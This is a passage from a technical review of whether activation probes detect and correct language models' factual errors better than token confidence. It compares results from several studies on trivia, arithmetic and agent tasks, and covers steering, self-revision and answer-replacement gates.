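The probe leads only in the two least accurate models and trails in every model that is right at least 21% of the time. The rank correlation between accuracy and the probe's lead is −0.79, where −1 would mean that the lead shrank with every increase in accuracy. Among seven unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

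The probe has a higher AUROC than confidence in the weak models because confidence does poorly there, not because the probe does better than usual. The lead reverses in the stronger models, mainly because confidence improves. From the two weakest models to the two strongest, the average AUROC of confidence rises by 0.15, while the probe's rises by 0.04. Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the AUROC of confidence and only 0.25 with that of the probe.

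Nearly all of the improvement in confidence's AUROC happens at low accuracy, where it rises from 0.575 to 0.749 as accuracy goes from 10% to 33%. It then stays at about 0.75 up to 64% accuracy. This agrees with the Gemma 3 results discussed earlier, in which confidence ranked answers about equally well at 60% and 75% accuracy. If the pattern is real, it applies to models that get most trivia questions wrong, and gives little reason to expect a probe to gain on confidence when accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

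The two leads are also small enough to be due to chance. GPT-2 Small answered about 60 of the 500 questions correctly and Pythia-160M about 45. With so few right answers, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation, which is more than either lead. Roy and colleagues also took the probe's best result from five positions but had only one score for confidence, which favours the probe. The deficits of 0.08 and 0.10 in the largest models are less likely to be due to chance, because those models gave more right answers, which brings the standard error closer to 0.025.

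Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives confidence a lead of 0.157 AUROC over the probe in Pythia-6.9B, but the results table gives 0.101. The larger figure comes from subtracting the probe's AUROC at the fourth answer token instead of its best AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives a lead of 0.087 and the table 0.081. The accuracies in the table also appear to include 52 easier questions from two side tests. On TriviaQA alone, accuracies range from 9% to 61% and the models stay in the same order, so the rank correlations don't change.

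### Accuracy or size?

The more accurate models are also larger, and the probe's lead correlates slightly more strongly with the number of parameters (rank correlation −0.86) than with accuracy (−0.79). Six of the seven models form three pairs of roughly equal size, which allows a crude check of whether accuracy matters apart from size.

| Pair | Less accurate model: accuracy, probe's lead | More accurate model: accuracy, probe's lead |
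|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small | 9.6%, +0.008 | 13.2%, +0.032 |
| GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B | 29.3%, −0.025 | 33.3%, −0.023 |
| Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8%, −0.101 | 64.1%, −0.081 |

In all three pairs of similar-sized models, the probe's lead over confidence is smaller in the less accurate model, whereas it should be larger if low accuracy helped the probe. The differences are within the noise, and the models in each pair come from different families with different training data. Qwen2.5-7B is also the only one of the seven models that its developers trained to follow instructions. Still, the trend across the seven models disappears when size is roughly equal, so the trend is weak evidence that accuracy is the cause.

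Size could matter because every probe had only about 400 questions to learn from, whatever the model's size. Activations consist of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, so a probe on the larger model has to find a useful direction among many more candidates.

The probe's deficit against confidence in the larger models may partly reflect too little training data. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied the same version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes on tens of thousands of TriviaQA questions and reached an AUROC of 0.758 at the end of the question. Roy and colleagues' probe reached 0.630 at the same point, and they found 0.752 for confidence. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and prompts. More flexible probes helped little, since replacing the logistic regression with a small neural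 network raised the AUROC by only about 1%.

The weakest models give very few right answers for a probe to learn from. Pythia-160M gave about 45, and only four fifths of them, about 36, were available for training. This should have handicapped the probe at low accuracy, so a larger training set might have increased its lead there too. We can't tell from these results whether the lead would have grown more at low or high accuracy.

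### A signal before the first token

A confidence score averaged over an answer can't be computed until the model has written it. A probe can give a score as soon as the model has read the question, which leaves time to look up a document or pass the question to a person. Roy and colleagues regard this early score as the main reason to use a probe. They also tried to correct errors by altering the activations along the probe's direction, without success. They compared the probe's AUROC at position 0, the end of the question, and position 4, the fourth token of the answer.

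| Model | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Two of the seven differences are significant at the 5% level. The one in Pythia-1.4B does not survive the Holm correction for testing seven models, although Roy and colleagues write that it does. Its *p*-value is 0.012, and the smallest of the seven would have to be below 0.05/7, or 0.007. The earlier table also lists a best AUROC of 0.726 for Pythia-1.4B, well above its 0.663 at position 0, so the signal can't peak at position 0 unless the two analyses used different layers or questions.

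For someone who wants an early warning, whether the AUROC at position 0 is above 0.5 matters much more than whether position 0 is better than position 4. That AUROC is between 0.60 and 0.66 in six of the seven models. GPT-2 Small, which is right 13% of the time, gives nearly as strong an early signal as Qwen2.5-7B, which is right 64% of the time. Apart from Pythia-160M, the models show no sign that the early signal depends on accuracy.

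An early warning could also come from the model's own output distribution. At position 0 the model has already computed a probability for every possible first token, and the entropy of that distribution is a confidence score too. Roy and colleagues didn't test it, so we don't know whether the probe would beat the best early alternative.

### How much of a probe's signal is confidence?

A probe that ranks errors less well than confidence does can still be useful if it catches errors that confidence misses. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much a probe adds to confidence. His probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Loss is related to whether an answer is right, but it isn't the same measure.

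In GPT-2 Small, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.289 when Carmichael removed the part of both the score and the loss that could be predicted from the top probability and the overall size of the activations. Removing the entropy of the output as well lowered it to 0.211. In a separate, stricter test, he trained a small network to predict the loss from the model's final layer and removed that prediction too, which left a correlation of 0.140.

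GPT-2 Small was the most favourable case. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation, with a maximum of 76%. Most of what a simple probe finds could therefore come from the output probabilities, which need no extra computation. An AUROC reported without controlling for confidence doesn't show how much the probe detects beyond those probabilities.

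Carmichael tested the same seven models as Roy and colleagues, apparently using the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training. The next table lists his remaining correlations beside their accuracies.

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Correlation left after controlling for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.382 |
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.288 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.105 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.296 |
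| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.106 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.240 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.255 |

The least accurate model has the most left over, but there is no clear pattern otherwise. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.43, which could easily arise by chance with seven models. The two low values belong to models with the same layout, 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that gather information from earlier tokens). A third Pythia run with that layout also scored low, at 0.100, while six Pythia models with other layouts scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the drop, because one of those six, Pythia-1B, is between the two low-scoring models in size.

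The signal is present early in training, even in models that later lose it. Carmichael followed Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B through ten saved versions from training. Near the start, the remaining correlation was about 0.3 in both. It fell in both midway through training and recovered only in Pythia-1B, which finished at 0.246, compared with 0.106 for Pythia-1.4B. Both models kept getting better at predicting text, and Pythia-1.4B finished as the better predictor. These two models alone would suggest that a probe adds less to a more accurate model.

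That conclusion would be hasty, because scores in other model families don't change consistently with size. Llama 3.2's score falls from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion, but Qwen2.5's stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads, yet score 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael concludes that, for a given training method, a model's layout determines whether the signal survives, and that changing the method changes which layouts lose it. The evidence for layout in Pythia is good but incomplete, because every 24-layer model there also has 16 heads.

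His work also supports the suspicion that the trivia probes had too little data. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the remaining correlation stayed near its floor until the probe had between 450 and 600 training tokens for every number in the activations. With fewer tokens, repeated runs agreed closely with each other, but on a value that was too low. Tokens and questions aren't equivalent, but Roy and colleagues had about one training question for every nine numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's activations.

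### One error in eight

Carmichael also tested what a probe would catch in use. He took probes trained on Wikipedia text and applied them, without further training, to three question-answering tests covering reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions, with three models on each. He flagged the 20% of cases with the worst probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the worst confidence scores. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, errors flagged only by the probe made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

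A monitor that flags cases at random would also find errors that confidence misses. If it flags 20% of all cases, it catches on average 20% of those errors. If confidence has already caught 40% of all errors, the random monitor adds 20% of the remaining 60%, which is 12% of all errors, again about one in eight.

Carmichael calculated the random figure only for predicting text with GPT-2 Small, counting a token as an error when its loss was above the median.

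| Share flagged by each monitor | Extra errors caught by the probe | Extra errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 13.0% |

The probe itself contributes 2 to 3 points here. On the question-answering tests, its contribution could be larger or zero, and there is no way to tell without the figure for random flags. Even a clear advantage over random flags would not account for lost coverage, because two monitors that each flag 20% of answers can together withhold almost 40%. The probe is justified only if the two monitors together beat confidence alone when confidence withholds the same total share of answers.

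The probe was poor at detecting false statements that read smoothly. On a set of these from the test of common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models.

### Another model's activations

A probe may predict a model's errors only by detecting which questions are hard, in which case it doesn't need that model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model that had read the same question.

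On three sets of factual questions, Gemma's own activations predicted its errors slightly better than any other model's did, by about 0.02 in AUROC. For Llama and Qwen, another model's activations predicted their errors as well or better. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions, so a signal that predicts one model's errors usually predicts the other's too.

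Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's activations did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, which would fit a signal that arises as the model recalls a fact. A model's own activations had no such advantage on two sets of mathematics problems, where another model's activations sometimes did clearly better.

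So a model's activations contain a little information about its own factual errors that other models' activations lack. The percentages reported alongside the differences imply that the own-model probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma on all the factual questions. At the best single layer, the advantage was as high as 0.08. Ashuach and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large, and found an advantage of about 0.02 on two of the three factual sets and none on the other. A larger model doesn't seem to have much more of this information.

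The study didn't compare these probes with token confidence, so it doesn't show whether a monitor beats token confidence at any level of model accuracy. It does suggest a way to keep a monitor working when the answering model gets worse. If the signal mostly reflects how hard the question is, the monitor could read the activations of a fixed, stronger model instead. It would still need new training labels, since a weaker model fails on different questions.

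### Wrong answers that the model repeats

A probe has a clear chance to help with errors that leave hardly any trace in the output. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) looked for such errors in FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company filings. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered every question eight times. When all eight of a model's answers agreed, they were still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

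Agreement can't rank these answers because they all have the highest possible score. Wang tried token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The best of these had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for probes. If accuracy is 80% and each AUROC is in the middle of its range, then by the AUGRC formula, probes would lead to about 22 fewer accepted errors per 1,000 of these answers.

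This is the clearest lead for a probe over output-based scores among the language-model results here, but it doesn't come from low accuracy, since the models were right on 77% to 85% of the unanimous answers. It comes partly from selecting only answers on which the samples agree. That selection leaves out the cases easiest to judge with output-based scores, where the model's uncertainty shows in its output. The probe's lead could well be smaller if all the answers were included.

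Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) created a different kind of hidden error in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, for example one ten times too large. The model then continued from the wrong number. They tested four small models, running one of them both with and without extended reasoning. A probe separated the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the best score computed from token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69.

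Yet the same probes did not predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer caused by the corruption. Their AUROC for this was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. The probes had learned to detect corruption, which predicted failure poorly because the models usually failed even without it. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered that by 4 to 8 percentage points.

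Suppose a model solves 27 of 100 clean problems and 21 of 100 corrupted ones, and a perfect detector removes every corrupted problem. Accuracy rises from 24% to 27%, while coverage falls to 50%. The detector's AUROC for ranking answers by correctness is 0.54. A monitor that detects its own target almost perfectly can therefore be almost useless for selective prediction, especially when base accuracy is low for reasons unrelated to that target.

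Goel and colleagues also report a rare case in which accuracy falls while the model's weights stay the same. When they switched on extended reasoning in Qwen3-4B, its accuracy dropped from 29% to 13% on clean problems and from 28% to 1% on corrupted ones. The probe still detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.99, while the best output-based score improved from 0.64 to 0.69, so the probe's lead shrank slightly as the model got worse. The target was corruption rather than correctness, and this is only one model, but the change is the opposite of what the trivia results suggest.

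### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simple method to build the probes that did so well on Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the questions it later answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, tested them on other subjects too, and compared them with each model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

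| Model | Trivia: probe | Trivia: stated | Cities: probe | Cities: stated | Word problems: probe | Word problems: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.502 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.540 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.570 | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.579 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.643 | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.601 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.499 | 0.598 |

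The cities questions ask which country a city is in, and the word problems come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are AUROCs.

On the trivia questions, the probe ranked best in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models tested. On a harder set about Olympic medals, it scored 0.770 in that model and 0.586 to 0.680 in the others. This is the opposite of what one would expect if probes did best in weak models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at predicting their own correctness, though they tested only one model of that size.

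A better probe doesn't always have a larger lead over stated confidence. Within the Llama family, the lead is smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model on all six datasets in the study, because that model's stated confidence is better too. On simple sums such as 5 plus 2, its stated confidence beats the probe, at 0.913 against 0.835. This resembles the trivia results of Roy and colleagues, where confidence gained ground as models improved. But the smaller Llama appears not to have been trained to follow instructions, so its answers to a question about confidence may mean very little. Compared with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were trained to follow instructions, the larger Llama shows a smaller probe lead on some datasets and a larger one on others. The six-dataset study didn't include token confidence, which was the stronger baseline in the trivia study.

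On the word problems, the trivia probes were close to chance in every model. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, so low accuracy didn't help the probes. The same probes did well on simple sums, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, so arithmetic itself isn't the obstacle. The trivia probes failed to transfer to the word problems, whereas probes trained directly on each dataset ranked its answers reasonably well. The results of Ashuach and colleagues imply an AUROC of roughly 0.8 for Gemma's own probe when they trained it on competition mathematics. A new kind of question can therefore weaken both the model and the probe, which is the risk described earlier for shifted inputs.

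### A test that would isolate accuracy

Testing whether low accuracy itself helps a probe requires changing a model's accuracy while keeping its size and layout the same. Experimenters can do this with versions of a model saved during training, like those Carmichael used. For example, two versions of Pythia-6.9B differ in accuracy but have the same size. An early version of Pythia-6.9B may also answer the same share of questions correctly as a late version of the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

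The procedure could look like this:

1. Choose at least three sizes of model from one family, and about ten saved versions of each.
2. Put the same 5,000 or more short factual questions to every version. Ten times as many questions as in the trivia study would cut the standard error at 12% accuracy from about 0.04 to little more than 0.01.
3. Train each probe on a separate set of questions, with the same number of right and of wrong answers for every version. Repeat with more examples until the AUROC stops rising, so that large models aren't at a disadvantage.
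4. Choose the layer and position on a third set of questions, so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.
5. Train a second classifier on the same examples, using only output probabilities such as the average token probability and the entropy.
6. Compare the probe with this classifier and with plain confidence on identical bootstrap samples of the test questions.

The trained classifier in step 5 matters because a probe is trained on labelled answers, while plain confidence is used without such training. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* how much difference such a classifier can make. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and trained a probe to predict whether that detail would disturb the model's confidence. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and beat every predictor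 based on the problem's wording or the model's written reasoning. But a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's output reached 0.727, and the difference was not statistically significant in a paired bootstrap on 135 problems.

A drawback of using saved versions is that the stage of training can affect a probe independently of accuracy. In Carmichael's two Pythia models, the signal that a probe could read fell and partly recovered during training while the models kept improving. Using several model sizes helps, because they reach the same accuracy at different stages. Pythia-6.9B also gets only 39% of TriviaQA right when fully trained, so the experiment would need easier questions to cover the accuracies at which people use language models.

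A useful second test would be to ask one finished model harder questions, using the control described earlier of discarding right answers at random until the accuracies match. If low accuracy is the cause, the probe's lead over confidence should be about the same in model versions with the same accuracy, whatever their size, and should shrink as each model trains. If the lead instead depends on model size, or disappears once the probes have enough examples, the trend in the seven trivia models had little to do with accuracy.

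## Why can a detector flag errors that it cannot correct?

Suppose a model answers B to a four-option question, and a detector that is never wrong flags the answer. We now know that B is wrong, but A, C and D are all still possible, and a random pick among them would be right a third of the time. An error detector helps only with recognizing that an answer is wrong, while correcting it also requires knowing a better answer and making the model give it.

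How far the alarm gets us depends on the number of possible answers. If each question has *k* options and we replace every flagged answer with a random pick from the others, accuracy becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)

For a model with a base accuracy *a* of 60%, this is 73% with four options and 64% with eleven. With two options it is 100%, because ruling out one answer leaves only the other. Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, studied a two-option problem, predicting whether the team batting second will win a cricket match. Their system can keep, replace or withhold each prediction. It answered 88.5% of inputs and got 82.4% of those right, which is 72.9% of all inputs, while their best base model got 70.2% right. If both figures come from the same test, the system must have corrected some errors, because withholding can't add right answers. But the figures may come from different tests,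 and Swarup and Hiremath don't report how many errors the system corrected.

On a question with four options, a perfect detector could find the right answer if it worked on every option. If it flagged the model's answer, B, we could run it on A, C and D and keep the one it didn't flag. The detector would have to compare different answers to the same question, but most tests so far have had detectors compare answers to different questions.

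### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

Roy and colleagues found that their probes ranked trivia answers less well than token confidence did in most models. They also tested whether the same probes could correct errors through steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output.

1. At the layer where the probe worked best, they averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction.
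2. When the model had read the question but not yet written anything, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations at that layer. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations.
3. The model then wrote its answer as usual, and they counted how many of its originally wrong answers had become right.

Steering corrected no errors in any of the 42 combinations of seven models and six strengths. Steering at the final layer didn't correct any either, and neither did sampling words with some randomness.

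It is odd that steering corrected exactly zero answers. The seven models gave about 2,550 wrong answers to the trivia questions, and steering each at six strengths makes about 15,000 attempts. If steering had changed many of those answers, even at random, a few should have come out right. If the models chose words at random, a few should have come out right even without steering. Roy and colleagues don't report how often the steered answers differed from the originals, or whether they were still readable. Steering would produce zero corrections if it were too weak to change any answers, or strong enough to turn them into nonsense. Counting the changed answers, and also steering along a random direction of the same length, would have helped to rule out these explanations.

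Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that their intervention may have been too narrow. They steered at one layer and one position at a time. They did not test steering at every token of the answer, changing several layers together, switching off individual attention heads, or copying in activations from a run that gave the right answer.

Other researchers have reported some success with steering. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which pushes activations towards "truth" directions during generation. They aimed to make answers more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Later variants combine several directions or target particular layers. Steering can probably correct misconceptions more easily than it can fill gaps in trivia knowledge. A model that repeats a popular myth has probably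 also seen the correction in its training data, but it may never have learned the answer to an obscure trivia question.

In a more recent experiment, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to judge whether its own answers were right (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*). When they blanked out the answer by replacing its tokens' input values with averages, the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break after the answer, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of the lost ability.

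That intervention changed the model's verdict on an answer, not the answer. It also had an advantage over Roy and colleagues' steering because the restored activations came from the same question and answer. A direction averaged over hundreds of questions can't contain the name or date that one of them asks for. At best, it could help the model recall facts more reliably.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

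A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail to identify which of several answers to a question is right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured the two abilities separately. They gave 4,000 factual questions from four collections to Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B and sampled ten answers to each question. Both models reason in writing before they answer, and the probe used the activations from the end of that reasoning, just before the answer.

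On TriviaQA, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.948. Xi and colleagues then measured how well the probe ranked the answers within each question, using only questions whose ten answers included both right and wrong ones. The AUROC fell to 0.743. Over all four collections, this within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how often each answer appeared among the ten did about as well, at 0.637 for Qwen3-14B and 0.669 for Ministral-3-8B.

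The ordinary AUROC hides this weakness because it hardly depends on comparisons within a question. Qwen3-14B gave about 7,290 right and 2,710 wrong answers on TriviaQA, which makes nearly 20 million right-wrong pairs. Ten answers to one question can form at most 25 such pairs, and only 266 questions had both right and wrong answers, so at most one pair in about 3,000 came from a single question. A detector that gave all ten answers to a question the same score could therefore have an excellent AUROC but could not help choose between them.

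Correction requires choosing among answers. Xi and colleagues drw 32 answers per question and compared picking the one with the highest probe score to taking a majority vote. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Questions | Accuracy of a single answer | Highest probe score | Majority vote | Right answer somewhere among the 32 | Share of errors a perfect choice would repair |
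|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% | 55% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% | 46% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25% |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% | 19% |

The probe and the majority vote are within a point of each other on three datasets, and the vote is 3.4 points ahead on NQ-open. Both miss most of the possible gain. On TriviaQA, the 32 answers included the right one for another 10% of questions, but the probe scored a wrong answer higher.

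The last column shows that the share of errors a model could correct tends to fall as the model becomes less accurate. A perfect choice among Qwen3-14B's own answers would repair over half of its errors where it was right 73% of the time, but only about a fifth where it was right 7% of the time. Ministral-3-8B follows nearly the same pattern, with the repairable share falling from 54% on TriviaQA to about 20% on the two hardest collections. The collections also differ in subject and style, so accuracy may not be the only cause. These percentages overstate how much a model could correct, because in 32 tries it will sometimes guess a right answer it doesn't know.

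Giving a model access to its own error signal doesn't seem to help it answer correctly either. Xi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B to state the probe's score as its confidence. This made its stated confidence far more accurate, but the model answered 74.8% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for a version trained the same way with the original scores.

These results also suggest why steering might fail. If a probe mostly detects whether the model has stored the fact needed to answer a question, then pushing activations along the probe's direction makes a missing fact look stored but doesn't supply it.

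### Asking the model to try again

A simpler way to seek a correction is to ask the model to answer again. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next token. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net correction of about 15% of the errors.

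Most of the errors remained because the model didn't detect them. It accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had detected the error.

A third is far better than chance for open-ended trivia, so Gemma often had a better answer available than the one it gave. But reflecting on the error may not have caused the improvement, since a new prompt can change an answer for many reasons. A majority vote over 32 answers raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4.2 points, slightly more than Gemma gained from its second try. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a self-correction method should beat a majority vote that uses as much computation.

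Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which revisions would succeed, using 856 cases in which the model had replaced a wrong answer. The model's stated confidence predicted success barely better than chance (AUROC 0.524), and a combination of several such outward signals did no better than chance. A probe on the activations at the line break after the answer reached an AUROC of 0.614.

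So the activations contain only a little information about which errors the model can repair. If scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier calculations, about 40% of the revisions in the higher-scoring half would be right, compared with about 33% of all revisions. Going back to the original answers in the lower-scoring half would reduce accuracy, because the originals were all wrong and about 26% of those revisions would be right. But the probe could help a system decide which revised answers to withhold.

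The signal was stronger in other tests. Its AUROC was 0.774 for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia. For Gemma, it was 0.862 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and between 0.81 and 0.86 when the researchers planted a wrong answer for the model to check. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the planted-answer result to a larger and more varied set of revisions. Another possible reason is that the planted errors included questions the model could already answer, so a probe could predict success by recognising known questions, which is what probes do best. The MNLI result may be high because the task has only three labels, so rejecting one leaves two.

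Against this reading, Kumaran and colleagues report that the probe still added information after they controlled for an estimate of whether the model knew the answer. But the test statistic for that comparison is about ten times the one for the 856 revised errors, so the comparison probably used a wider set of answers. If it did, we can't tell from it whether the control would make a difference for the errors alone.

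### What a replacement can gain and lose

Replacing an answer is riskier than withholding it, because a system that replaces right answers creates new errors. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, measures three things separately: how well a score ranks errors, how accurate the remaining answers are when the system abstains, and how many outcomes change when it replaces the flagged answers. The change in accuracy from replacement is

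Δ = *p*·[*e*·*r* − (1 − *e*)·*h*]

where *p* is the share of answers the gate flags, *e* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *r* is the share of those errors that the replacement repairs, and *h* is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. AUROC doesn't determine *r* or *h*. A detector could flag every error perfectly and still gain nothing, if every replacement were wrong too.

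The formula also shows how the effect of replacing flagged answers depends on base accuracy. The gate from the earlier calculations passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the replacement always differs from the original and each question has only one right answer, every flagged right answer becomes an error, so *h* is 1. The table shows the results for this gate per 1,000 inputs if a third of the flagged errors are repairable, as with Gemma.

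| Base accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers repaired | Net change | Repair rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 35 | 12 | −83 | impossible |
| 80% | 80 | 140 | 47 | −33 | 57% |
| 50% | 50 | 350 | 117 | +67 | 14% |
| 20% | 20 | 560 | 187 | +167 | 4% |

When a model is right 95% of the time, this gate does harm even if it repairs every error it flags, because it flags nearly three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Replacing flagged answers becomes safer as the model gets worse, but the repair rate is likely to fall below a third. For Qwen3-14B, even a perfect choice among 32 answers would have repaired only a fifth of the errors on the hardest questions, and the available selection methods repaired about 1%.

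Whether revision raises accuracy depends as much on which answers the gate rejects as on the model. Gemma rejected only 2% of its right answers, so its revisions could raise accuracy even from a base of 75.5%. A system can also reduce the harm from rejecting right answers by drawing a new answer that is allowed to match the original.

Sethi tested a verifier on Qwen2.5-3B in MiniHouse, a text game in which the model moves around a house and handles objects. At each step, the verifier gave the model the same request in three other wordings. If fewer than half of the replies matched the original action, the verifier replaced that action with a randomly sampled one. The agreement score separated successful games from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But the model succeeded in the same 11 of 30 games with the verifier as without it, and using the verifier required more than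 four times as many calls to the model.

This is the clearest example in these studies of a gap between detecting errors and correcting them, but it comes from only 30 games with 26 different set-ups. Outcomes again matched exactly in a longer run of 90 games, though Sethi estimates that this is still consistent with an average effect of up to 10.9 percentage points. Sethi also didn't record how often the verifier replaced an action in these games, so it may have tried many replacements without success or hardly any.

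A second experiment tested a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model got only four wrong, and the verifiers never replaced an answer, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether replacement works. Even correcting all four errors without introducing new ones would not have been statistically significant. A paired test at the 5% level needs at least six changes in the same direction, because six fair coins all land the same way with a probability of 3%, and four with a probability of 12.5%.

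In a separate check on the same 60 problems, Sethi drew a new answer whenever most of the repeated samples disagreed with the original. This happened twice, and one of the new answers was right. Judging by the reported AUROC, both original answers were wrong. Two attempts are too few to estimate a repair rate.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played 60 games of MiniHouse and won 52 on its own. The three versions with a verifier each won 54 or 55. A version without a verifier, which sampled two to four actions at each step and took the most common one, won 56. These included every game that the model lost on its own but won with a verifier. So the improvement may have come from the extra samples rather than from detecting errors.

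Sethi points out that this kind of test is harder with accurate models, because a gate that leaves right answers alone can't repair more errors than the model makes. The model would make more errors on more difficult tasks, though fewer of them may be repairable.

### Which errors are repairable

A model sometimes writes down the right answer while reasoning and then gives a different one. Xi and colleagues searched Qwen3-14B's written reasoning on TriviaQA for the correct answer. It appeared in 76% of the attempts, and the model's final answer was right in 89% of those. The other 11% account for about 30% of all its wrong answers. The true share could be somewhat lower or higher, because a text search can match a name that the model mentioned for another reason or miss a correct answer that is worded unusually. These errors are the best candidates for repair, since a method only has to choose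 between answers that the model has already produced.

For 147 of the 1,000 questions, none of the model's ten attempts contained the right answer. The model may still have known some of these answers. Xi and colleagues also trained its earlier base version on answers that the finished model had written, and this version mentioned the right answer at least once for 23 of the 147. Some of these 23 may be due to chance, because ten attempts are few. Others may be facts that the finished model had stored but could rarely recall. A different prompt, longer reasoning or retraining might recover such facts, but choosing among the answers the model already gives can't.

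If the fact is missing from the model, the model cannot reliably supply it however it is used, so the system needs an outside source, such as a search engine, a stronger model or a person. A detector is still useful because it can signal when to consult one. It only needs to detect that a question is unfamiliar, so a probe's weakness at comparing answers matters little.

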